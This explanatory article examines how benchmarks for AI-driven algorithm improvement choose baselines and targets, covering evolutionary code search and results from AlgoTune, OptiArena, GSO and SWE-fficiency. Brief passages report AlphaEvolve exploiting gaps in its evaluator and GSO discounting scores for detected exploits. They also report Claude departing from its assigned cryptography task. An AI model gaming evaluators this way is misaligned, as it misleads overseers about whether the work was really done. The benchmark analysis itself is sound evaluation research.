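# Can language models improve existing algorithms? How benchmarks set the baseline and the target

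## What it means to improve an algorithm, and how a test of it is built

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a kind of problem, such as sorting a list of numbers or finding the shortest route between two towns. A program is an algorithm in a form that a computer can run. Most useful problems can be solved by many algorithms, some far better than others, and computer scientists have spent decades finding better ones. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write programs, and researchers now test whether they can also improve on existing algorithms. They give a model a working program, or a problem and the best published result for it, and measure whether the model can do better.

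Improving an algorithm can mean making a program produce the same output in less time, making it find a better solution to a problem that has many acceptable ones, or proving that a new algorithm needs fewer steps than the existing one when inputs are large.

### Three things called improvement

Shorter running time is the easiest improvement to picture. Google trains its Gemini models using a kernel, a small routine that a chip runs over and over. This kernel multiplies large matrices, which are grids of numbers. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's system of the same name found a better way to divide the multiplication into pieces. The kernel then computed the same product 23% faster. Gemini's training time fell by only 1%, because the kernel is just one part of the training job.

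Optimization problems are different because the output itself can improve. In online bin packing, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must immediately put each one into a bin, using as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, picks the bin with the least room in which the item still fits. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used a language model to search for a better rule. On lists of 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the new rule used 0.03% more. On a standard set of much shorter lists, the gap was narrower, at 5.81% against 5.30%. The new rule uses the tightest bin only when the item nearly fills it, and otherwise chooses one that leaves more room, which avoids small gaps that no later item will fit. This score hardly depends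 on speed, so a rule that took twice as long to decide but saved a bin would win, provided it stayed within the time limit.

The third kind of improvement needs no running program. Theorists describe an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the size of the input, $n$. An algorithm that takes $O(n^2)$ steps needs at most some constant times $n^2$, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the work. A proved limit of this kind is called an asymptotic bound. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of $n$ given whole numbers add up to zero. The textbook algorithm for it takes $O(n^2)$ steps, and for decades nobody lowered the exponent. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) says one reason people thought the exponent could not be lowered was that many had tried and failed, which is not mathematical evidence.

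In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponent for 3SUM, proving a bound of $O(n^{1.9992})$. It also lowered the bound for APSP, the problem of finding the shortest path between every pair of points in a network, from $n^3$ to $n^{2.9995}$. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it, and Claude then verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into computing a chosen few entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Known methods either computed every entry or computed the wanted ones one by one. The new algorithm adapts a matrix method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted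 entries.

A result can be a landmark in this sense and make almost no difference to running time in practice. With a billion numbers, $n^2$ is only about 1.017 times $n^{1.9992}$, so the new bound saves less than 2% of the steps, before counting the constant factors that the notation hides. The list would need roughly $10^{376}$ numbers before the saving reached one half. Some gains are larger. Later the same month, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) lowered the bound for deciding whether a logical formula over $n$ variables, with at most three in each clause, can be true. An internal Claude model found an algorithm whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than $n$, which the long-standing Exponential Time Hypothesis had ruled out.

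Some results fall between these kinds. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve searched for it as an optimization problem, minimizing the number of multiplications, but the solution is itself an algorithm. Anyone can check the count without timing anything.

Benchmarks mostly test running time and solution quality, because a computer can measure both by running the program. Claude developed the 3SUM algorithm outside any benchmark. An Anthropic employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it produced the algorithm instead, in a session of 16 million output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes) with no human input.

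### The parts of a task

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a common way of scoring. In an invented example of a task, a model receives a starting program that sorts a certain set of long lists in 10 seconds. A human expert has already rewritten the program to do this in 4 seconds. The model's version takes 7 seconds.

Whether that counts as a success depends on two choices that the task's designer made beforehand. The baseline is the program or value the designer measures improvement against. The speedup is the baseline's runtime divided by the new program's runtime, so with the starting program as baseline, the model's speedup is 10/7, or about 1.43. The target is the result the model must reach or pass. It may be any speedup above 1, or the expert's speedup of 2.5. For a problem such as circle packing, it is usually the best published value. Suppose also that the programming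 language comes with a library routine that sorts the same lists in 3 seconds.

| Baseline | Target | Model's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program, 10 s | Any speedup above 1 | Speedup 1.43 | Success |
| Starting program, 10 s | The expert's speedup, 2.5 | Speedup 1.43, a speedup ratio of 0.57 | Failure |
| Library routine, 3 s | Any speedup above 1 | Speedup 0.43 | Failure |

The speedup ratio in the middle row is the model's speedup divided by the expert's. The model's program is the same in all three rows.

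The evaluator is the program that checks and scores a submission. Here it would run the new routine on every list, confirm that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, and record the time. For larger software, the evaluator often runs a simulator instead of the real system. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: the code of a real system is often too long for a model to read at once, and a simulator can be orders of magnitude faster. The score then depends on how closely the simulator matches the real system.

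A test also has a search budget, which is the number of runs, model calls, dollars or hours that a system may use. Reaching 7 seconds on the first try is a different achievement from reaching it after 10,000 tries. A careful designer also includes a held-out test, which in this example is a set of lists on which the model got no feedback while it worked.

In real tasks, the starting program and the baseline are sometimes the same and sometimes different. For bin packing, Romera-Paredes and colleagues used best fit as both. They developed the new rule on short lists and then tested it on longer ones as well. They also looked for the largest possible cap sets, which are collections of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a line. The starting program for that task was a trivial function that gave every point the same priority, and the value to beat was the size of the largest set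 in the literature.

### How evolutionary code search works

A model can attempt such a task in one go, or it can write, test and revise its code. Many of the published records come from a third method, evolutionary code search, in which a model repeatedly rewrites programs and its later prompts include the better versions. Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, call this kind of work "tool-creating" because the model produces a program that people can reuse without calling the model again.

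Evolutionary code search is based on ordinary local search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with the problem of drawing as many links as possible between 50 points without creating a triangle or a four-sided loop. A local search could start from a random drawing and keep every small change that raises the score. Evolutionary code search instead changes a program that produces the drawing. Each step takes far more computation because it calls a language model, but many good constructions have a short description in code, so the search can work with thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates.

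The loop runs as follows.

1. A person writes the evaluator, supplies a starting program and describes the problem.
2. The search framework, the software around the model, picks a few stored programs, favouring those with high scores, and puts them into a prompt. FunSearch, the system behind the bin-packing rule, usually picked two. It labelled them version 0 and version 1 in order of score, and added the empty heading of a version 2.
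3. The model writes the new version.
4. The evaluator runs it, discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives invalid output, and otherwise scores it.
5. The framework stores the program with its score, and the cycle returns to step 2.
6. The loop stops when a program is good enough, when the budget runs out or when the researcher ends it.

FunSearch kept several separate populations of programs, called islands, because a search that kept only the best program could soon get stuck on small variations of it. Every four hours, it deleted all the programs on the half of the islands whose best programs scored lowest, then restarted each of those islands with the best program from a surviving one.

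Georgiev and colleagues usually evolved programs that are themselves search methods. The evaluator gives each program a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and scores it by what it finds. One slow call to the model can then lead to a fast search through millions of candidates. This works well, but the results depend partly on ordinary computing power.

Genetic programming, a method of evolving programs, is older than language models. It required people to design the permitted changes by hand, often anew for each problem, whereas a model trained on large amounts of code can propose sensible edits without such a list. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which appeared in December 2023, evolved a single function, typically of 10 to 20 lines, and drew about a million samples from its model. AlphaEvolve, which followed in May 2025, could rewrite whole files of up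 to hundreds of lines and needed only thousands of samples. Google DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems, where it matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. A year later, Google DeepMind's second *AlphaEvolve* report (2026) described it as a regular tool in the design of the company's AI chips. Google Cloud made it generally available to customers in July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

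### From a beaten target to a claim about ability

If a model beats its target in even one run out of a thousand, that is enough to show that the algorithm, such as a sorting routine, has been improved. It shows that the model can improve algorithms only if seven premises hold.

1. The baseline was a fair one. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the starting program that users give AlphaEvolve is typically naive and unoptimized. A large speedup over such a program may be no more than a competent programmer would get in an afternoon.

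2. The target was demanding. If any speedup above 1 counts, a trivial edit may pass.

3. The measured difference is real. The same program takes a slightly different time on every run. A drop from 10 seconds to 7 is probably not an accident, but a drop from 10 to 9.8 could be.

4. The new program still does the job. A sorting routine could get faster by silently dropping duplicates, and an evaluator that checked only the order would let it through. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit gaps of this sort, for instance where a condition had to hold everywhere and the evaluator tested only a finite set of points.

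5. The result repeats. Chance enters both into what a model writes and into which programs the framework selects. In the bin-packing experiments every run beat the baseline, but FunSearch found its record cap set in only 4 of 140 runs. Peran and colleagues want developers of open systems to publish the whole distribution of results and not just the best one.

6. The model produced the gain. People choose the formulation and write the hints, and the framework and the computing budget contribute too. In one experiment by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve found a much better construction once they had told it that one of that size was possible.

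7. The ability carries over to other problems. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, list several things that a high score can reflect: a new algorithmic structure, better settings for an old one, a recombination of ideas the model already had, or a program that fits the quirks of its evaluator. A program of the last kind is no help with the next problem.

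Which premises need the most work depends on the kind of improvement. The 3SUM bound did not rely on measured running times, and the proof in Lean shows that the algorithm works. The exponent to beat had stood for decades, so the baseline and target are hard to fault. It is still unclear how often Claude would succeed at such a problem, how much it owed to earlier work such as Coppersmith's, and what else it could do. For a sorting routine whose running time fell from 10 seconds to 7, all seven premises are in doubt until someone checks them.

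## Choosing the program that improvements are measured against

In the sorting example, a drop from 10 seconds to 7 means little if no programmer would have chosen the 10-second routine. Benchmark designers take their baselines from several sources, and a program can beat a baseline from any of them without using a better algorithm.

| Baseline | A gain that needs no better algorithm |
|---|---|
| A routine from a general-purpose library | Dropping checks and options that the task never uses |
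| A working application, as supplied | Switching on a compiler option |
| A general solver with a time limit | Stopping sooner with a solution about as good |
| Code for one processor or an ordinary chip | Using more processors or a faster chip |

Users may welcome any of these gains, but the gains are weaker evidence that a model can improve algorithms. How much weaker depends on the task.

### Library routines

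AlgoTune is a benchmark of 154 numerical programming tasks contributed by domain experts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, says they include gzip compression, AES encryption, convex optimization and singular value decomposition (a way of breaking a matrix into simpler parts). The baseline for each task is a reference implementation from a popular library such as SciPy, scikit-learn or CVXPY. A model has a fixed budget per task to edit and run its code, measure which parts take the most time and check that the output is correct. The software around the model keeps the fastest valid version. The main score is the harmonic mean of the speedups, which gives small speedups more weight than an ordinary average does.

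Libraries such as SciPy and CVXPY are harder to beat than a first draft because many people have worked on them for years. But their routines have to serve every user. SciPy's linear algebra routines check by default that a matrix contains no infinite or undefined values. CVXPY accepts a wide range of convex optimization problems in something close to mathematical notation, translates each into a standard form and passes it to a separate solver. A program written for a single task can skip the check and the translation, and it can build in facts such as the size of the matrix or the position of its zeros. This makes it faster, but it may fail on inputs that the library handles.

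A high AlgoTune score is good evidence that a model can specialise code. To show that the model has found a better general method, someone would have to run its routine on the full range of inputs the library accepts.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *AlgoTune*, a curated set of the published results for 18 systems, counts any speedup of at least 1.0 as a pass and anything lower as a fail, so a program exactly as fast as the library gets the same result as one that is 100 times as fast.

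### Whole applications

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, gave agents 32 working programs to speed up. An agent here is a model plus software that lets it edit files and run commands. Most of the programs are established scientific applications, such as weather models and molecular simulations, previously used in student supercomputing competitions. No known patch shows where time could be saved, so the baseline is the program as supplied. Each agent has eight hours per task. Its score is the average share of the baseline's runtime that it saves, so a twofold speedup scores 50%. On version 1.1 of the benchmark, 16 agents scored between 25.5% and 67.4%.

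The supplied programs have, in the designers' words, "varying degrees of tuning". The easiest way to speed up a poorly tuned program is to change how it is built and run, without touching the source code. Liu and colleagues measured how much speedup this alone would give. They fixed the settings in advance: the compiler's highest standard optimization level, each application's own option for vector instructions (which process several numbers at once) and one thread or process per processor core. On 31 of the 32 tasks, these settings gave a speedup of less than 1.25. The exception was GROMACS, a molecular simulation program whose vector option was off by default. Switching it on made the program 2.23 times as fast. GPT-6 Astra's three runs on GROMACS reached speedups of 2.18 to 2.21, so eight hours of work achieved no more than switching on that option. When Liu and colleagues used the programs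 with these settings as the baseline, every agent's score fell by only 0.5 to 2.4 points, so poor configuration explains very little of the overall result.

The quality of the code itself is harder to judge. For a task in which a small language model generates text, Liu and colleagues wrote the program themselves in NumPy, Python's standard library for arrays. All twelve agents they tested on version 1.0 cut its runtime by 85% to 94%. On seven other tasks, including the ocean model NEMO and the atmosphere model ICON, none of the twelve reached a speedup of 1.25. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was not among the twelve, reached at least 1.25 on all seven in version 1.1, which has the same 32 tasks with revised instructions and checks. The earlier results were therefore partly due to the agents' limits, rather than a lack of room to improve the programs.

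The largest speedups came from specialisation. One supplied program solves a large system of linear equations by successive approximation, which suits many kinds of matrix. The task uses only one very regular kind, for which a known transformation splits the system into separate equations that each need a single division. After seeing earlier agents' attempts, Liu and colleagues wrote a solver of this kind that ran 21 to 22 times as fast as the baseline. A program written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran about 26 times as fast as the baseline, but only about 1.2 times as fast as the human solver.

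### General solvers

People usually tackle planning problems, such as routing vehicles or scheduling machines, with a solver, a program that takes a mathematical description of the problem and searches for the best solution. *FrontierOR* (2026) has 180 tasks from published research papers on such problems and uses the commercial solver Gurobi as its baseline. Gurobi receives the whole problem at once and runs for up to an hour on one processor core. A language model reads a description in plain language and writes its own program, which may call Gurobi. The program succeeds on a test case if its solution breaks none of the problem's rules, is at most 1% worse than the baseline's and takes no longer to find.

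Gurobi can prove that a solution is the best possible, but for 52.3% of the large test cases the benchmark records only the best solution Gurobi had found, without a proof. In the median such case, that solution was 24.3% away from the proved limit on how good any solution could be, and the real optimum may lie anywhere between the two. A program can succeed on such a case by finding a similar solution in 59 minutes, even if a far better one exists.

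Measuring against Gurobi can make a model look better on the tasks that the designers classed as hard partly because Gurobi struggles with them. Claude Fable 5, the strongest of twelve models, found valid solutions within 1% of Gurobi's on 60% of all test cases and 53% of the hard ones. Yet its success rate, which also counts speed, was 39% on all cases and 51% on the hard ones, because Gurobi was so slow on those that the model's programs finished first more often.

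Most of the source papers had proposed a specialised algorithm for their problem, so a tougher baseline was available. The designers reimplemented all 180 methods in Python and scored the models again. The average success rate of the twelve models fell from 20.0% to 13.7%. Claude Fable 5's rate on the hard tasks fell from 51% to 20%. Almost all of that drop was due to running time, since the share of its solutions that were good enough fell only from 53% to 51%. Some of the original methods relied on other programming languages or on features of particular solvers, so the reimplementations may be slower than the originals, and the models could do even worse against the originals.

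A company that would otherwise use Gurobi on a single core may care about the 51%, but the 20% is the relevant number for judging whether a model designs algorithms as well as specialists do.

### Parallel code

Spreading work over many processors adds another choice, because a program's speed on 16 processors can be compared with its own speed on one or with that of a different program. Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026), in *HPCAgent-Bench*, a collection of 722 small computing routines, chose a common baseline program for each task. They define the efficiency of a program on $P$ processors, for a problem of fixed size, as

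$$\eta(P) = \frac{B}{P \times T(P)},$$

where $B$ is the baseline's runtime on one processor and $T(P)$ is the new program's runtime on $P$ of them. A value of 1 means that the new program is as fast as the baseline would be if 16 processors made it exactly 16 times as fast. Their reason for not using the program's own one-processor time is that slow code scales well. A slow program spends most of its time on calculations that the processors can share, so the time they need to exchange data hardly matters. An invented example with a baseline of 20 seconds shows how far apart the two measures can be.

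| Program | 1 processor | 16 processors | Efficiency against itself | Efficiency against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 s | 7 s | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Fast | 10 s | 1.25 s | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Anyone who compared each program with itself would prefer the one that takes more than five times as long.

The baseline also has to be a sensible program for one machine. For scientific routines, Budanaz and colleagues take the fastest of three versions: ordinary C, C parallelized automatically by a compiler, and Python compiled to parallel code by Numba. In one experiment, where the baseline was plain C, they left out every routine whose reference version calls a standard linear algebra library, because an agent could have gained a large speedup just by calling that library.

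A large speedup can also come from a faster chip. On a set of 40 loop routines, the model Qwen3.8-27B reached an average speedup of 3.2 with C programs on an ordinary processor and 43.1 with programs for a graphics processor, written in the language Triton. Both speedups were measured against Numba programs on the ordinary processor. The hand-tuned Triton programs that Budanaz and colleagues supply for comparison average 36.5. Much of the 43.1 speedup therefore comes from the chip, and the model did about as well as an expert using the same chip.

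The speedup can change with the machine even if the programs stay the same. Budanaz and colleagues ran the agents' C programs and the same baseline on a second computer, which had 72 cores. The average speedup rose by a factor of 1.61 because the agents' programs used the extra cores better than Numba did.

A well-optimized baseline leaves less room for improvement. For gelu, a simple operation in neural networks, the baseline is a PyTorch routine that already runs in parallel. Over 20 runs at the default settings, Qwen3.8-27B had a median speedup of 1.33 on gelu, while another model, OSS-120B, had a median of 0.76, which is slower than the baseline. On a text-search routine with a less optimized baseline, Qwen3.8-27B had a median speedup of 9.65 and a best run of 99.5.

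### Weak and competent starting programs

These benchmarks differ in so many ways that nobody can tell how much of the difference in results comes from the baseline. *OptiArena* (Peng and Wang, September 2026) kept the tasks the same and changed the starting program. It tested twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on programs that play five games: Breakthrough, in which two players race their pieces across a board; Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides; Othello; Connect 4; and 2048, a single-player game of sliding and merging numbered tiles.

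The models never play. They edit the code that chooses the moves, starting either from a deliberately weak program or from a competent one.

| Game | Weak starting program | Competent starting program | Score, weak and competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | Takes the move that looks best right now | Searches ahead and skips hopeless lines of play | 0.00 and 0.12 |
| Othello | Flips as many discs as possible | Searches ahead and skips hopeless lines of play | 0.00 and 0.00 |
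| Hex | Estimates the shortest connection, without search | Looks ahead at threats from its best candidate moves | 0.00 and 0.00 |
| Connect 4 | Searches ahead in the simplest way and prefers the centre | Searches more efficiently and judges positions better | 0.06 and 0.18 |
| 2048 | Always prefers the same directions | Searches ahead and allows for random new tiles | 7.80 and 9.35 |

The scores are win rates against a fixed opponent, except in 2048, which has a points scale of its own.

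A model gets five edits, without tools or web access. For each edit, it receives a program, the rules and some feedback, and returns a complete new version. The evaluator tests each new version in three quick games. A fixed rule then selects one version, which may be the starting program, and the evaluator tests that version in 50 held-out games against an opponent whose code the model has never seen.

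To express progress from a weak start, Peng and Wang use a gap-closing ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{new program's score} - \text{weak program's score}}{\text{competent program's score} - \text{weak program's score}}$$

A ratio of 0 means no progress, 1 means the new program has caught up with the competent one, and a higher ratio means it does better. In Breakthrough, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma-4-26B both reached 1.33. Their programs won 16% of the games, compared with 12% for the competent program, so the ratio is $(0.16 - 0)/(0.12 - 0) = 1.33$. They won 8 games out of 50, and a 12% win rate would be 6. Chance could easily explain a difference of two games.

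The ratio works only if the two starting programs differ clearly in strength. In Othello and Hex, both lose every game, so the formula would divide by zero. Peng and Wang instead count how often the new program picks the same move as a strong engine. For Connect 4, which computers have solved completely, they count how often it picks an optimal move. For 2048, they measure progress from the weak program towards a strong reference program. They call the result "capability" in each case and average it over the five games.

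When the twelve models started from weak programs, their mean capability scores ranged from 0.31 for Mistral-Small to 0.67 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These averages overstate how much the models improved the programs, because the weak programs already score above zero. The weak Connect 4 program chose an optimal move 81% of the time, and nine of the twelve models did not change that figure. The weak Othello program agreed with the strong engine on about 40% of moves, and the weak Hex program did so on 3%. A model that changed nothing would therefore average about 0.25, not far below the lowest score.

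Most of the progress came in the game 2048, where eleven models improved on the weak program and five outperformed the strong reference. In Breakthrough, four models improved and eight stayed at zero. Five models raised their win rate in Connect 4, but only two of them chose optimal moves more often. A program can win more often without playing better by exploiting an opponent that looks only a few moves ahead.

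Much of this progress came from standard programming techniques. Of the 60 selected programs (twelve models times five games), 24 contained a known algorithm that the starting program had lacked, 30 had more elaborate rules of thumb, and six were the unchanged starting program. In 2048, for example, MiniMax-M2.7 replaced the fixed preferences with a two-step search that weights new tiles by the game's actual odds, 90% for a 2 and 10% for a 4.

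When the models started from competent programs, win rates improved little or not at all. Over the four two-player games, the models' average change in win rate ranged from −0.05 to +0.12, with Gemini 3.5 Flash highest, and eight of the twelve averages were below zero. Win rate could miss improvements in Othello and Hex because the competent starting programs never beat their opponent. A new version could play much better and still lose every game, and all 24 results for those two games were exactly zero.

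### Losses from programs that nobody changed

By Peng and Wang's own count of the edits, most of the negative results they treat as evidence that models damage working code came from unchanged programs. When the models started from competent programs, the selected version was the unchanged starting program in 47 of 60 cases, an improved version in 8 and a damaged one in 5. If an unchanged program always scored the same, only 13 results could differ from zero, but the published table has 33, of which 18 are losses and 15 are gains. At least 13 of the losses and 7 of the gains must therefore belong to programs identical to the baseline.

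The largest changes in the table may not come from real edits. Peng and Wang list DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain of 0.37 in the game 2048 as the best result from a real edit, but the table also contains a gain of 0.50 for Qwen3-14B in the same game. The largest loss they attribute to an edit is 0.16, while the table contains a loss of 0.44.

Fifty games are a small sample. If a program's true win rate is 0.18, the difference between two separate measurements of it has a standard deviation of nearly 0.08, and a drop of 0.08 is the most common result in the Connect 4 column. The programs also search until their time runs out, so the same code may play worse on a busier machine. Ten of the twelve Connect 4 results are drops, which is more than independent errors would usually produce. One possible reason is that the baseline's win rate was measured too high by chance, which would make every comparison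 with it look like a drop.

The firmer finding is that in 47 of 60 cases, none of the five edits displaced the competent program. This may partly reflect weak feedback, because each edit was tested in only three quick games. A program that had doubled its win rate from 18% to 36% would still win none of them about a quarter of the time, and the selection rule could pass it over. More edits did not help in an extra experiment, where the median change from a competent start was 0.00 with 10 edits and −0.02 with 15.

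### Familiar names and newer models

Connect 4 and Othello are old games, and models have probably seen many programs that play them. To check whether recognition explains the gains from weak starts, Peng and Wang repeated that part of the test with the games disguised. They replaced the usual game terms and the names in the code but kept the rules the same. If the models relied on familiar names, their capability should have dropped. On average it was 0.043 higher in the disguised version, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.043 lower to 0.124 higher, so there is no sign that the familiar names helped overall.

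The results vary by game. In Breakthrough, the models did better by 0.139 with the real names, but the interval is wide and includes zero. With the disguise, they did better by 0.298 in 2048 and by 0.059 in Othello. The test is limited because a model can still recognise a disguised game from its rules. Searching a few moves ahead is also a standard method for almost any board game, so a model can use it without knowing the game's name. Peng and Wang did not repeat the disguise with competent starting programs.

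The main experiment used a single seed and one style of prompt, so the ranking of the twelve models could change in a second run.

*OptiArena* leaves out several stronger models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, both tested in *FrontierOR*, came out in June and July 2026, before *OptiArena* appeared. It also doesn't cover the models tested in *Accelerate Bench*, which were Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The two benchmarks also set very different working conditions. In *OptiArena*, a model could edit a competent program five times, at an average cost of at most about 26 cents per edit, and could not run its own code. In *Accelerate Bench*, an agent had eight hours to build, test and time the program as often as it liked, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made all 32 programs at least 1.25 times as fast. Nobody has yet tested the newer models on *OptiArena*'s competent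 game programs, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the models and how much from the time and tools they had.

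## Using a human expert's improvement as the target

A test needs a demanding target as well as a good baseline, such as the expert's 4-second routine in the sorting example. Real examples are easy to find because developers of widely used software regularly publish changes that make their code faster. The benchmarks GSO and SWE-fficiency turn these changes into tasks. The model gets the code from just before the change, and the evaluator compares the model's version with the developer's.

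### How a developer's change becomes a task

Open-source projects keep their code in repositories that record every change (a commit) and the code before and after it. In *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) built 102 tasks from ten codebases, including the data library pandas, the image library Pillow and llama.cpp, which runs language models. They used language models to find commits that seemed to be about speed, gather the discussion around them, and write test programs that use the software as its users would, such as having llama.cpp answer a set of chatbot prompts. They ran each test on the code before and after the commit, and kept the commit if several tests became much faster. Finally, they checked the remaining candidates by hand and removed those with weak tests or results they could not reproduce.

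The agent receives the code, instructions for building it and one of the performance tests, then submits a patch (a set of edits to the code). The patch succeeds if it passes the correctness checks and the new code reaches at least 95% of the speed of the developer's version over all the tests, including those the agent has not seen. In the sorting example, a routine would have to finish in about 4.2 seconds. The agent's instructions are to make general improvements and not to tune the code to the inputs in the test it can see. Epoch AI's *GSO* prints the full prompt.

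The score depends heavily on the level of the target. In the first results, from 2025, the best model, Claude 4.0, wrote a correct patch in about 70% of attempts, but fewer than 5% reached 95% of the speed of the human expert's code.

Some of the successes were better algorithms. Shetty and colleagues describe a task about TIFF images, which can hold many frames. Pillow counted the frames by loading them one by one, so the work grew with the square of their number. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a version that follows the pointers from one frame to the next without decoding anything, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of frames. The code ran about 4.2 times as fast. On another Pillow task, the same model only added two compiler options, although the project's builds were already optimized and the developer's speedup had come from hand-written vector instructions.

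In *SWE-FFICIENCY*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) took 498 tasks from nine Python libraries for data science and scientific computing, including NumPy, pandas and SciPy. They selected the tasks in five stages, starting from pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers discuss and then accept or reject.

1. Collect the accepted pull requests of the nine projects up to 12 March 2025. There were 96,457.
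2. Keep those that mention a word such as "speedup" or "benchmark" and leave the project's tests alone, since new tests usually mean new behaviour. This left 9,257, and a further check removed edits that did not really change the code, such as new documentation.
3. Rebuild the software as it was at the time, and keep a pull request only if at least one existing test runs the code it edited. This left 1,041.
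4. Write a workload for each one, a short program that shows the difference in speed between the old code and the new.
5. Run the tests and the workload before and after the change, and keep the pull request only if the time saved is more than twice the standard deviation of the measurements. This left 498.

The fourth stage took the most human effort in *SWE-fficiency*, nearly 200 hours according to Ma and Reddi (2026). Ma and colleagues also tried having a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write the workloads, but on 47% of them the expert's patch made no significant difference to the running time. Such a workload would make the target useless, because a model could match the expert's measured improvement by doing almost nothing.

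Both benchmarks contain only improvements that somebody has already found, and in both the agent receives a program that exposes the slow code. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* that engineers usually first work out which part of a large system is worth speeding up. A model could match every expert in these benchmarks without being able to identify that part.

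### The speedup ratio and the first results

GSO counts successes and failures. Ma and colleagues also wanted to measure how far a patch falls short of the expert's or exceeds it, so they use the speedup ratio, which is the model's speedup divided by the expert's. Both speedups are relative to the code before the change. If the expert made a workload 5 times as fast and the model made it 1.2 times as fast, the ratio is 1.2/5 = 0.24. A ratio of 1 means the two versions are equally fast.

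A ratio of 0.24 represents much less than a quarter of the expert's improvement, because an agent that changes nothing still gets a ratio above zero. Its speedup is 1, so if the expert's speedup was 5, its ratio is 1/5 = 0.2. If the expert's speedup was only 1.1, its ratio is 0.91. A patch that fails the tests gets the same ratio as no patch, with a minimum of 0.001.

Ma and colleagues first tested 15 models, giving each one attempt per task and a limit of three hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall ratio, 0.225, followed by GPT-5 with 0.157. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 beat the expert on 43% of the tasks, and GPT-5.2 did so on 52%, despite an overall ratio of only 0.148. A model can beat the expert this often and still have a low overall ratio because the benchmark's averaging gives the worst tasks very heavy weight. The 0.225 is therefore a poor guide to how Claude Opus 4.5 did on a typical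 task.

The agents that fell short had often worked on the wrong part of the code. More than 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the models never edited. The agents also typically stopped after 30 to 50 of the 100 allowed actions. In one pandas task, the expert avoided a slow conversion of the data and made the workload 20.5 times as fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut for data without missing values, which made the workload 2.3 times as fast, for a ratio of 0.11.

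### Scores in 2026

Scores on GSO rose quickly. According to GSO's update at the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%. The highest score in Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO*, a collection of results from the benchmark's official reports, is 44.1% (45 of 102 tasks) for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 scored 40.2% (41 tasks). GSO's own leaderboard also lists scores reduced for detected exploits.

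The Stanford collection seems to overstate some of the lower scores. GPT-5.2 scores 32.2% there and 27.5% on the official leaderboard. Both figures fit 28 successes, out of 87 tasks in the collection and all 102 on the leaderboard, so the collection seems to leave out tasks without a recorded result.

LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* gives MiniMax M3 a ratio of 0.348 as of June 2026, well above the 0.225 of the benchmark's first results. None of these lists includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did well on the scientific applications in *Accelerate Bench*, so the lists probably understate what the newest models can do.

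Chen and colleagues collected the results of eight models that had entries on both leaderboards by 30 April 2026. The table shows five of these models.

| Model | GSO: successes | SWE-fficiency: overall ratio | SWE-fficiency: median ratio | SWE-fficiency: tasks faster than the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 1.006 | 258 of 498 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 1.004 | 259 of 498 |
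| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.986 | 212 of 498 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 0.102 | 0.993 | 235 of 498 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.950 | 228 of 498 |

The medians are all close to 1, so on a typical SWE-fficiency task these models' patches were about as fast as the expert's. An overall ratio of 0.155 does not show this. Many of the patches that beat the expert's must have been only slightly faster, since a patch that is 0.1% faster counts.

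Matching an expert's patch is also much harder in GSO than in SWE-fficiency, so a claim that a model is as good as a human expert means little without knowing which patches it was compared with. GPT-5 beat the expert on 46% of the SWE-fficiency tasks but came within 5% of the expert on only 7% of the GSO tasks. The developers' changes in GSO average 108 lines, compared with 49 in SWE-fficiency, and about 60% of the GSO tasks need changes in languages other than Python, which the early models handled badly. GSO also times tests that the agent has not seen.

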